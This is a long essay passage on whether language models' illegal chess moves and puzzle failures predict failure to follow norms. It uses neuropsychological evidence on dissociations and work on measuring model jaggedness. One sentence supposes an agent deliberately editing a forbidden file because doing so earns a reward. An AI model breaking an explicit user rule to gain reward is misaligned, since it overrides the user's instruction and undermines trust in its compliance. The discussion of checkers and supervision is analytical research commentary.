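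| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that follows the rules on 99% of moves will therefore almost always fail with nine discs, and one that follows them on 99.99% of moves will almost always succeed. Both models nearly always follow the rules, but an observer who records only whether the tower was solved could conclude that the first cannot follow them and the second can. A small improvement in reliability can look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

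However, this arithmetic does not fully explain Apple's results. If a model solves the five-disc tower 95% of the time, a constant error rate predicts that it will solve the eight-disc tower 66% of the time, but Apple found almost no successes at that size. With a constant rate, the first mistake should also come after about the same number of moves, on average, whatever the size of the tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, so its error rate must have changed with the size of the task.

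Length cannot be the whole problem either. In a puzzle about ferrying people across a river under restrictions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed by about the fourth move, although the version with three pairs of people needs only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples because larger river puzzles are rare on the web. If they are right, models follow familiar rules better than unfamiliar ones of similar difficulty, which would be a problem for anyone who wants a model to obey a new rule.

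The main rebuttal, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes the collapse to requiring models to write out every move. In its test, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, instead wrote a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The rebuttal also points out that a long solution is not necessarily hard, because each move follows almost mechanically from the last.

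The program shows that the models had the solution method available, though they might simply have recalled it, since programmers have written out this example many times. It does not refute Marcus, who complains that models state rules and then fail to keep them. Lack of space does not explain the failures at eight discs either. Fifteen discs need 32,767 moves, which would exceed the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed even at two tokens a move, but eight discs need only 255 moves. The program is still useful in practice, because a computer can run it and get every move right, just as a computer can count the letters in a word when a model would miscount them.

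*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises a different objection, that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution, so failing them should not count against a model. But the Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, so the objection does not affect the results Marcus relies on. The paper also mentions the interpretation that the models' reasoning shrank because they in effect recognized that they would not finish and reduced their effort. The models both gave up on tasks and broke their rules, which are different failures.

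### Which norms resemble chess?

Chess rules are exact, and in most of these tests the game ended after one illegal move or a few in a row. Many norms, by contrast, have exceptions, as when a doctor breaks a confidence to prevent a murder, and people can often repair a lapse by apologizing. An assistant that is tactful in 99% of 511 conversations will be tactless in about five, which most people would call a good record. A model with the same 99% reliability on each move will almost always fail a nine-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 511 moves.

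Exceptions also make many norms harder to follow than the rules of chess, in a way no chess test measures. A chess player never has to decide whether the rule about bishops should give way to something more important. Whether a model makes illegal moves is therefore poor evidence of whether it can judge when to keep a confidence.

Some instructions do resemble the rules of chess. Suppose a user tells an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software) "never edit this file", and then gives it a job that takes 300 steps. The rule is exact, and one edit may destroy something valuable. If the agent had a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at each step, it would finish the job without breaking it only 74% of the time.

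But the agent's error rate may be very different from its error rate at chess. To obey, it has to remember the instruction and recognize when a command would change the file. It does not have to reconstruct the positions of 32 pieces, and most of its steps may not involve the file at all. It might also edit the file deliberately, because doing so earns a reward, and a count of accidental illegal moves would not help predict that.

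Chess is better evidence about rules that an agent must apply using a changing record. An agent might have to stay within what is left of a budget after dozens of purchases, or stop contacting customers who have withdrawn their consent at different times. If it loses track of who has withdrawn, it will break the rule even if it understands the rule and is disposed to follow it. Poor state tracking directly causes violations of such rules, so a model's illegal chess moves are a reason to test it carefully on them.

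*LLM Chess* comes closer to the file example than ordinary chess does, because it measures whether a model keeps to a simple procedure over a long game. The model is told to reply with one of three permitted actions, and it can request a list of legal moves. On average, ordinary models made about one game-ending error every 50 turns, and reasoning models made about one every 190. These averages make the models look slightly better than they are, since they leave out more than ten models that never won or drew a game. Results for individual models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from no game-ending errors for o3 to failure in most games for DeepSeek-R1, which is a good reason not to generalize about "LLMs" from any one model.

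### Making illegal moves impossible

One reader of Marcus's post proposed using software to enforce the rules instead of relying on the model to follow them. The software can restrict the model's output to a fixed set of valid options, for example by blocking every token that would lead outside the set. The reader compared this to the way legal systems allow only certain ways of deciding a case. In chess, an ordinary program can list the legal moves in any position, and a model restricted to that list cannot make an illegal move, whether or not it understands the rules. For the file, the equivalent is to deny the model permission to edit it.

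But legality is only a small part of what people want. The random opponent in *LLM Chess* has never made an illegal move, but it plays terribly. A model restricted to permitted options could likewise choose the worst of them every time.

Where restriction is impractical, cross-checking can help, as it does in human institutions. If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and the model corrects them, accuracy per move rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of completing a nine-disc tower without a mistake rises from 0.6% to 60%. Boaz Barak suggested in the same discussion thinking of current models as employees with measurable skills and a small probability of doing something completely crazy. Such employees can be useful under supervision, but nobody would fully trust them with sensitive infrastructure.

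The calculation assumes that the checker will catch the model's errors, which is doubtful when both are the same model. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini propose moves and another copy, with more time to reason, make the final choice. The system did slightly better with three proposers than the final chooser did alone, and slightly worse with five. Their further experiments suggest that it can help to combine a model that reasons well but follows instructions badly with one that has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

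Both remedies also need a way to detect violations. A chess program can detect any illegal move, and an operating system can detect unauthorized access to a protected file. No program can list the honest replies to a grieving customer, or reliably reject every reply that is accurate but misleading. A second model or a human reviewer can judge such cases, but then the safeguard depends on how well the reviewer understands the norm.

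## What does brain damage teach about inferring one deficit from another?

Brain damage can leave a person unable to do one task but still good at another that seems to need the same ability, or more of it. It can also destroy people's social conduct while sparing their intelligence. So even in people, one deficit is only sometimes good evidence of another, and neuropsychologists have worked out fairly precisely when it is.

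Researchers who study brain damage face the same kind of problem as Marcus does when he reasons from the rules of chess to laws that protect people. They too have guessed which abilities depend on which, and individual patients have proved some of those guesses wrong.

### Why one patient is not enough

In a dissociation, a person has lost one ability and kept another. This does not by itself show that separate parts of the mind handle the two, as the psychologist Karl Lashley's 1930 experiments on rats illustrate. Rats that lost more than 15% of their cortex, from any region, had serious trouble with a complex maze they had learned, but they could lose as much as 50% and still run a simpler one. The difference arises because the complex maze takes more cortex, not because rats have separate organs for hard and easy mazes.

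A resource artifact is an apparent dissociation that arises only because one task demands more than the other. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed this problem in 1955, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) reconstructs the reasoning. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. Suppose that patients with this damage can still tell things apart by touch. The temporal lobes may be dedicated to vision, or they may serve both senses, with sight more vulnerable to damage. More patients of the same kind would not settle the matter, but it would help to find a patient with damage elsewhere who can tell things apart by sight but not by touch. If sight were merely more vulnerable, that patient should have trouble with sight as well. Teuber called this pair of opposite cases a double dissociation.

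The best-known example comes from research on memory. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needed everything short-term memory needed and more. This theory fitted the patient HM, who could repeat six digits but could not retain new events after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes. But it could not explain the patient KF, who after a severe head injury could repeat only the first of two digits, yet learned and retained new material normally. Tim Shallice told his colleague Elizabeth Warrington that such a patient was theoretically impossible when she first described KF to him.

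KF failed at the task that seemed more basic and passed the one that seemed to depend on it. Marcus's premise is that whoever fails at chess will fail at protecting people. A system with KF's pattern, failing at chess but succeeding at protecting people, would refute that premise. The reverse pattern would not, because the premise is compatible with failing only the harder task.

Two failures that occur together are also weaker evidence of a shared cause than they seem. Separate abilities may rely on neighbouring areas of the brain, so a single stroke can damage both. Davies explains that this is why neuropsychologists usually distrust arguments that infer a shared component from deficits in the same patient. The illegal queen move and the sarin recipe did not even come from the same model, since ChatGPT made the move and Claude wrote the recipe.

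### What the inference assumes

Cognitive neuropsychologists use patients to find out how healthy minds work. Davies lists three assumptions that let them do so:

1. The mind consists of somewhat independent components, as a stereo system does.
2. Damage can weaken or remove components, but it does not add new ones or reorganize the rest.
3. All healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way.

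If damage reorganized the mind, a patient's remaining abilities would reveal the new arrangement instead of the original one. Patients do find ways around their deficits, but they can do this by using intact components in new ways, which doesn't violate the second assumption. A patient may therefore score normally on a test even though the ability it is meant to measure is damaged.

The third assumption lets researchers combine evidence from different patients. If HM's and KF's memories had been built differently before their injuries, their opposite deficits would be weak evidence about how anyone else's memory works. A long dispute about reading shows how hard this assumption is to check. Many patients who lose their grasp of word meanings also misread irregular words, for example by pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "mint", but others read them correctly. To explain the difference, David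 Plaut proposed that healthy readers vary in how much they rely on meaning when they read aloud. Max Coltheart called this circular, because researchers rarely know how a patient read before the injury.

None of the three assumptions is a truth of logic, and each would need separate evidence before anyone applied it to a language model.

### How one system can look like two

A double dissociation can still be a resource artifact. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes two patients who have lost different amounts of the same resource, such as attention. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss, while performance on another holds up until about 30% of the resource is gone and then drops steeply. A patient with 75% left scores 75 on the first task and close to 100 on the second, while a patient with 30% left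 scores 30 and perhaps 10. Each patient does better on a different task, although they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost.

If two patients differ only in severity, the milder patient does better on both tasks. Shallice therefore required each patient to do better than the other on one task. HM and KF meet this requirement, because HM repeated more digits and KF learned more new material.

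Crossing scores rule out a single resource only if having more of it never lowers either score. A careful proofreader, for instance, would be more accurate but slower than a hasty one, so their scores would cross even though they differ only in caution. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which both scores rise and another in which one rises while the other falls. Caution alone cannot produce both patterns if more of it always improves accuracy and reduces speed.

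Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, agree that a reversed association then rules out a single process, but they correct Dunn and Kirsner's claim that the processes behind it must be independent. In their counterexample, the level of one process determines the level of the other. As one grows, the other declines faster and faster, so performance on a task that uses both first improves and then gets worse.

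Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, doubts that double dissociations reveal how the mind is built. He imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but eats peanuts and another who is allergic to peanuts but eats prawns. People digest the two foods with nearly the same system, and the double dissociation comes from small chemical differences. Someone who knew no anatomy, though, might conclude that the digestive systems are separate. Chater also describes two athletes with blisters, one from throwing the javelin and one from putting the shot. Each can still do the other event, because the two events press on different parts of the same hand.

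These examples show that a double dissociation can be very sharp even when the systems behind it overlap almost completely. This is a serious problem for anyone mapping the mind, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether failure at one task predicts failure at another. Knowing that a guest cannot eat prawns is no reason to conclude that they cannot eat peanuts, however much of the digestive system the two foods share. Marcus's argument needs a prediction of this kind, so it would be weakened if the two abilities dissociated for any reason.

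### Dissociations by chance

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) produced double dissociations in a system with no separate parts to damage. They trained a small neural network to form English plurals and past tenses, both regular ("house", "houses") and irregular ("mouse", "mice"). They then made 1,065 damaged copies, each missing a different random 3% of its connections. Most became moderately worse, but some did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett argue that these copies just fall in the tails of a bell curve. They add that neurologists write up the patients with interesting symptoms, who may also come from the tails.

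The extremes were rare in a later study. Plunkett and Bandelow (2006), in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, damaged a network 13,720 times, removing 1% of its connections each time. Their strictest definition of a dissociation required a copy to keep at least 95% of its original performance on one kind of word and no more than 50% on the other. Davies reports that 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones. Only one copy showed the reverse, and without it there would have been no double dissociation.

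Davies puts the chance that two randomly chosen copies of this network will form a double dissociation at about 1.3 in a million. But 13,720 copies make about 94 million pairs, and 126 of those qualify. So if a researcher tests two random patients and finds opposite deficits, that is strong evidence against a single system like this one. The evidence is much weaker if the researcher searched thousands of records for the most striking pair. Striking AI mistakes collected from the internet are weaker evidence for the same reason.

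Davies's answer to all these objections is that double dissociations were never meant as proofs. Neuropsychologists infer the best explanation of what they observe, as other scientists do, and a chance result in a network is one more explanation to compare. The comparison can be put in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the two abilities have separate components than if they do not. Suppose a double dissociation is 20 times as probable with separate components as without them. Observing one should move someone who began at 10 to 1 against separate components to 2 to 1 in favour, but someone who began at 100 to 1 against should still be at 5 to 1 against.

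Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment supplies only one term of the ratio. Davies suggests getting the other by damaging a network with separate routes for regular and irregular verbs. A single network lost irregular verbs more than a hundred times as often as regular ones, which is also informative because an account with separate components gives no reason to expect that imbalance.

Davies's answer is persuasive, but if a double dissociation only shifts the odds, its value depends on how well researchers understand the alternative explanations, and they often understand them badly. In Plaut's model of reading, for example, damage to one pathway mainly affected abstract words and damage to another mainly affected concrete words, although both pathways handled both kinds. Magnuson (2023) notes that random damage to either pathway could cause either deficit. Someone who saw only the errors could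 not tell which pathway was damaged.

### When a gap between two scores is unusual

Everyone is better at some things than others, so a gap between two scores needs a standard of comparison. Psychologists express a score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of a comparison group. A patient who scores −3 on task X and −1 on task Y has a gap of two standard deviations. How unusual that is depends on the correlation r between the two tasks in the comparison group, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The difference between two such scores has a variance of 2 − 2r, so the size of the gap, relative to the gaps that people normally have, is

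z = (z<sub>X</sub> − z<sub>Y</sub>) / √(2 − 2r)

For the patient with −3 and −1, and assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between the tasks | z for the gap | People in the comparison group with a gap this large in this direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.41 | 1 in 13 |
| 0.5 | −2.00 | 1 in 44 |
| 0.8 | −3.16 | 1 in 1,300 |

Whether a pair of scores is unusual therefore depends on how strongly the two measures correlate. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with state troopers who must arrest a "very unusual" man and know only how two suspects, Fred and Charlie, score on two measures. Charlie is far from the average on both, and Fred is fairly close to it on both. If the measures are unrelated, the troopers should arrest Charlie. If the measures correlate at 0.9, they should arrest Fred, because his scores diverge while Charlie's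 go together as expected.

Bates and colleagues then studied two groups of patients in a Rome hospital, 204 with suspected language problems and 146 with suspected neglect, a failure to notice one side of space. The correlations between pairs of tests ranged from 0.21 to 0.84. Methods that ignored the correlation missed many patients with unusual gaps between their scores, especially when the tests correlated strongly. Unreliable tests cause the opposite error, because noise weakens the correlation and produces meaningless gaps.

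The choice of comparison group also matters. Healthy people make almost no mistakes on many clinical tests, so their scores vary too little to show how the tests are related. Bates and colleagues prefer to compare a patient with other patients. This is sensible, but it changes the question to whether the gap between the patient's scores is unusual for someone with a brain injury.

The formula also treats the comparison group's average, spread and correlation as known exactly, although many studies have only a few healthy controls. If a patient's score on a single test is two standard deviations below the average of ten controls, the patient appears to be in the bottom 2.3% of healthy people. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimates from ten people raises that figure to about 4.5%. John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite's Revised Standardized Difference Test makes a similar allowance for the gap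 between two scores.

Crawford and Garthwaite also tightened the definition of a dissociation. The older rule required only that a patient be impaired on one task and within the normal range on the other. With a cutoff at −2, a patient who scored −2.05 and −1.95 would qualify. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Dissociations* page, the revised rule requires that the patient score significantly below controls on one task and that the gap between the patient's two scores differ significantly from the gap in controls. *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies by Monte Carlo Simulation* (Crawford and Garthwaite, 2005) reports computer simulations in which the older rule often diagnosed dissociations in healthy people, while the revised rule rarely did.

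Researchers have applied this test to knowledge of norms. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* compares what 19 patients with a form of dementia that affects the front and sides of the brain know about the meaning of social behaviours with what they know about the consequences. It reports that one kind of knowledge can be impaired without the other. Testing 19 patients at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, so the study used a threshold of 0.26% for each patient.

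### Losing conduct and keeping intellect

The most famous dissociation involving norms is the case of EVR, the chief accountant of a home-building firm. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. Before the surgery, he had been prudent and responsible at home and at work, according to Schneider and Koenigs (2017).

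Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio reported in 1985 that EVR still did well on tests of intellect afterward. But against the advice of family and friends, he put all his savings into a business with a man of doubtful reputation whom his old firm had fired. The business failed, he went bankrupt, and his wife left him. Eslinger and Damasio called his condition acquired sociopathy.

Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested EVR's social knowledge in 1991. He could think of ways to handle awkward social situations, foresee their likely consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. He appeared to understand norms but fail to follow them, so his good answers in the laboratory were a poor guide to his behaviour outside it.

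EVR also struggled with decisions that involved no norms. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) describes how he could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared seating plans and menus, drove to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still could not choose. He may have lost a general ability to weigh options, with social disaster as one result. Messimeris and colleagues reviewed later studies of groups of patients with damage in this region and found mixed evidence even about simple choices. Some patients chose less consistently than healthy people, but the effects were small and did not always appear.

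His social knowledge may also have had gaps that Saver and Damasio's tests did not cover. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 patients with damage in this region were worse than 23 healthy people at interpreting emotion from nonverbal expression. Someone who can say what to do when a friend is upset, but cannot tell that the friend is upset, will often do the wrong thing. The study found no such deficit in nine patients with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes, but with so few patients it could easily have missed a modest deficit.

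Frontal damage does not always cause sociopathy. In *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) found 85 published cases of acquired sociopathy, which they thought surprisingly few given how long doctors have been describing such patients. They also cite patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes but no sociopathy. Because they selected cases for antisocial behaviour, these 85 cases cannot show how often the damage leads to it.

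Their review also casts some doubt on the assumption that all healthy people have the same mental architecture. In four closely matched patients, Daniel Tranel and colleagues found that damage on the right had changed a man's personality and damage on the left had changed a woman's, while damage on the left in the other man and on the right in the other woman had no such effect. Four people are too few to establish a difference between the sexes, but if the difference is real, pooling such patients is riskier than it seems.

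Of 89 people with traumatic brain injuries, 60.7% reported little emotional empathy, the capacity to share what others feel, compared with 31% of similar healthy people. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) reports that the patients' empathy was not significantly related to their mental flexibility, planning or verbal ability. People rated their own empathy, which is a weakness because many people with brain injuries have little insight into how they have changed.

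### Losing an ability and keeping an understanding of others

EVR's case counts against inferring good conduct from intelligence. Marcus infers in the other direction, from a basic failure to an inability to follow norms, so patients who have lost a basic ability are more relevant.

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who could hardly understand or produce a sentence. He still passed tests of whether he understood that other people can hold false beliefs. In 2007, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported on two people with amnesia who could not recall any episode from their own past but did as well as healthy people on a range of tests of understanding others' thoughts and feelings. Before these results, it was reasonable to think that people understand other minds by putting the situation into sentences or by remembering how they once felt.

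This evidence comes from only three people, all of whom lost language or memory as adults. They may have needed language or memory to learn to understand others, but not to keep understanding them. Understanding what someone thinks is also only part of judging how to treat them.

These patients and EVR do not together show a double dissociation, because that requires testing both patients on the same two tasks. EVR failed at conduct in daily life, whereas the patients with aphasia and amnesia passed laboratory tests of understanding, which EVR might have passed too. Still, one clear case refutes the claim that nobody can understand other minds without fluent language.

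### Damage before a child has learned the norms

EVR had 35 years to learn how to behave before his operation, and memories of what he learned could have survived in undamaged parts of his brain. Patients with damage in early childhood therefore give better evidence about what a person needs in order to learn norms.

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in infancy, one at three months and the other at 15 months. Both grew up in stable homes but lied and stole from childhood on, and punishment did not change their behavior. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas as young children typically do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

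*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a boy, B.W., who was born with a malformation on the left side of the same region. His intelligence was normal. From the age of six he stole, lied and manipulated others, and punishment one day had no effect on what he did the next. He once hit his father on the head with a wrench in revenge for being restrained the day before. His parents' ratings on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits gave him a score of 32, while three of his siblings scored 10 or 11. The siblings' lower scores make family upbringing an unlikely explanation.

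Boes and colleagues say that other patients injured early in life had impaired moral judgment and behaved worse than patients injured as adults. If this pattern holds, the region helps people learn norms and act on them, and adults who lose it keep much of what they have learned. The same injury would then cause different deficits depending on when it happened.

But the pattern rests on a few people. B.W. also had epilepsy, and after surgeons operated on him they found abnormal cells in his left amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, so his moral behaviour may have had more than one cause. The early damage could also have impaired his learning indirectly, because a child who cannot control his impulses is likely to have fewer friends and more conflicts with adults, and so less chance to learn norms from ordinary life.

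### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, callousness, impulsiveness and irresponsibility. Eslinger and Damasio contrasted EVR with psychopaths, who, they said, never learn acceptable patterns of behaviour. Psychologists disagree about whether psychopaths fail to learn what is wrong or know it but do not care.

Evidence for ignorance comes from a 1995 study by James Blair, who compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. Most people, including young children, think that hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that talking in class would then be fine. Blair's psychopaths did not draw this distinction. They said that both acts would be wrong whatever the rules were, an answer someone might give to seem reformed.

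Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive in a 2012 study of 109 prison inmates. They told the inmates how many of the listed acts most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at picking out those acts, although some components of the score, including lack of emotion, did predict mistakes. Maaike Cima and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion in their 2010 paper, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. Their 14 psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

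Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and sorting acts into two kinds is a limited test of moral understanding. On balance, the evidence suggests that psychopaths know the common moral rules, at least well enough to identify violations. It does not show whether they understand why the rules matter. Blair's result is also a reason for caution about tests of moral knowledge in general, because people who benefit from giving a good answer may give one whether or not they would act on it.

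### Why the inference usually works among healthy people

In everyday life, people often infer one weakness from another, and they are often right because human abilities correlate. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

The strength of the correlation determines how much one failure reveals. Suppose someone scores two standard deviations below average on one task, which puts them in the bottom 2.3%. If scores on both tasks follow a normal distribution, the prospects for the other task are as follows:

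| Correlation between the tasks | Best guess for the other score | Chance of being below average | Chance of being in the bottom 2.3% too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 66% | 5% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.8 | −1.6 | 99.6% | 25% |

With a correlation of 0.5, someone who does terribly on one task will usually be below average on the other, but even with a correlation of 0.8, they usually won't be equally bad at it. An employer who rejects applicants after one terrible test is therefore making a sensible prediction, but will turn away many people who would have done the job adequately.

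Abilities correlate partly because they share causes. Bates and colleagues mention education and intelligence, and among patients also the severity of the injury, which tends to lower all scores together. Shared causes are also why it is so alarming when an adult explains the rules of chess and breaks them ten minutes later. Healthy adults rarely do this unless they are drunk, exhausted or not trying, and any of these would make them dangerous in a reactor control room. The worry is about the probable cause of the mistake, so it would mostly disappear if the person turned out to have misread an unfamiliar style of chess piece.

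Correlations between mental tests are also weak evidence of how well test scores predict decent behaviour. Few people would expect a friend who is very bad at arithmetic to be worse than others at keeping promises, and among Williams and colleagues' patients, cognitive scores did not predict empathy.

A correlation measured in one population is a reliable guide only to members of that population. Before his operation, EVR's competence with money and his reliability as a husband went together, as they usually do. Afterwards his test scores were still good, but a business partner who relied on them would have made a serious mistake. Language models were never part of the population in which psychologists measured these correlations, so researchers have to measure the correlations in models separately.

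## How uneven are language models, and do their abilities separate inside?

By late 2026, language models were so uneven that their best work was a poor guide to their worst. Studies of small models have also found that they use largely different internal mechanisms for different tasks, even tasks people would consider closely related. Both findings make it harder to infer from how a model handles chess how it would handle laws that protect people, although none of these studies tested norms.

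The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

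In the same month, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the group's standard for employees on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and that graders apply the standards they would apply to a colleague. In the October tests it describes, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

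This striking contrast is between two kinds of hard task. Planning a research project takes skill, and most people would fail Epoch's standard too. The proof was also a single success, guided by an expert and checked by computer, whereas Epoch's figures are averages over tasks that people have to grade by hand. Miscounted letters and illegal chess moves are better examples of failure at tasks most people find easy.

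Models also differ in where they are strong. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index, a record at the time, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### Measuring jaggedness

A model has a jagged profile if its strengths and weaknesses are much more uneven than a typical person's, or form a different pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to measure this in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Their method compares models with groups of people, rather than with an ideal of being equally good at everything, because people are uneven too. A model would count as smooth if the same things were easy and hard for it as for people.

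They first express the model's score x on each task in human standard deviations, where μ is the human average and σ the human standard deviation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z − average z)² )

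A model that is equally far above or below people on every task gets an index of 0. The worked example uses AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | Mathematics | z | Visual reasoning | z | Jaggedness index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
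| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores. Gemini 3 Pro is less jagged than its predecessor because it improved much more at the puzzles, where its predecessor was weak, than at mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to show how jagged a model is. The human baselines also differ, because the mathematics scores are relative to experts and the puzzle scores are relative to average people. Both models would score higher in mathematics if the baseline were average people. If both reached the cap of 3, their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

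The tests also have different maximum scores, so even a model that answered everything correctly would look somewhat jagged. It would score 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.47. Part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 may have happened because Gemini had little room left to improve in mathematics.

The index also does not account for how strongly the two abilities correlate in people, which neuropsychologists need to know before they call a gap unusual. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are 3.01 standard deviations apart. If the two abilities were uncorrelated in people, about 1 person in 60 would have a gap at least that large in the same direction. If the correlation were 0.5, about 1 in 770 would, and about 1 in 29 would have a gap at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, which is smaller. These figures are rough because the baselines are mismatched, but they suggest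 that a model could be quite jagged by this measure and still have a profile that some people share.

Any measure of jaggedness depends on which tasks researchers choose. Morris and colleagues consider three kinds: mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, and the jobs people actually give models. They also distinguish a model from the system around it. A model that miscounts letters would look less jagged if researchers let it use a code interpreter.

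### Would a smoother model be safer?

Morris and colleagues give two opposing views of what jaggedness means for safety. One is that a model with superhuman coding or scientific skill but little awareness of context could be dangerous, because it might pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that was powerful but had no judgment.

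On the other reading, a highly jagged model may be a specialist that cannot act alone. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, specialist knowledge and other skills, and a model that lacks one of them needs a person to fill the gap. A smoother model would be better able to carry out a complex plan without help. The improvement in Gemini's weaker skill would then slightly raise the risk, whereas on the first reading it may lower it.

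Both readings can be right, because they concern different weaknesses. Poor long-term planning limits the harm a model can do by itself, while poor foresight makes harm more likely. The index cannot distinguish these cases because it does not show which tasks a model is bad at. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish the whole profile alongside the index, and note that nobody has yet established how jaggedness relates to actual risks.

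Neither reading settles whether a model would follow norms. A model with little awareness of context would often misjudge what a norm requires, but even a model that was good at everything could break norms it understood.

### Why are models jagged?

The simplest explanation is that developers train models more on some things than on others. Olmo 3, for example, spelled poorly largely because it lacked practice. Rewards may also be uneven. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model gets a reward when a program can confirm that its answer is correct, which is easy to arrange for mathematics but hard for graphic design. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may increase jaggedness by pushing models towards specific goals, and that more or different training text may reduce it. They tested neither hypothesis.

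#### Gaps between known points

The economist Joshua Gans has turned the idea of uneven coverage into a mathematical model. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at scattered points on it. Between two of these points it has to interpolate. The true answers wander randomly between the points, so even the best guess becomes less reliable further from them. At a distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

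ab / (a + b)

Gans compares this to a bridge with pylons at the known points. Suppose its spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. By the formula, the error is 0.5 in the middle of a short span and 2 in the middle of a long one. The average span is 5 metres, but long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so a person at a random point on the bridge is on a span that averages 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into a model's weak areas more often than you would expect from counting those areas. When the known points fall at random, users land in gaps that are, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

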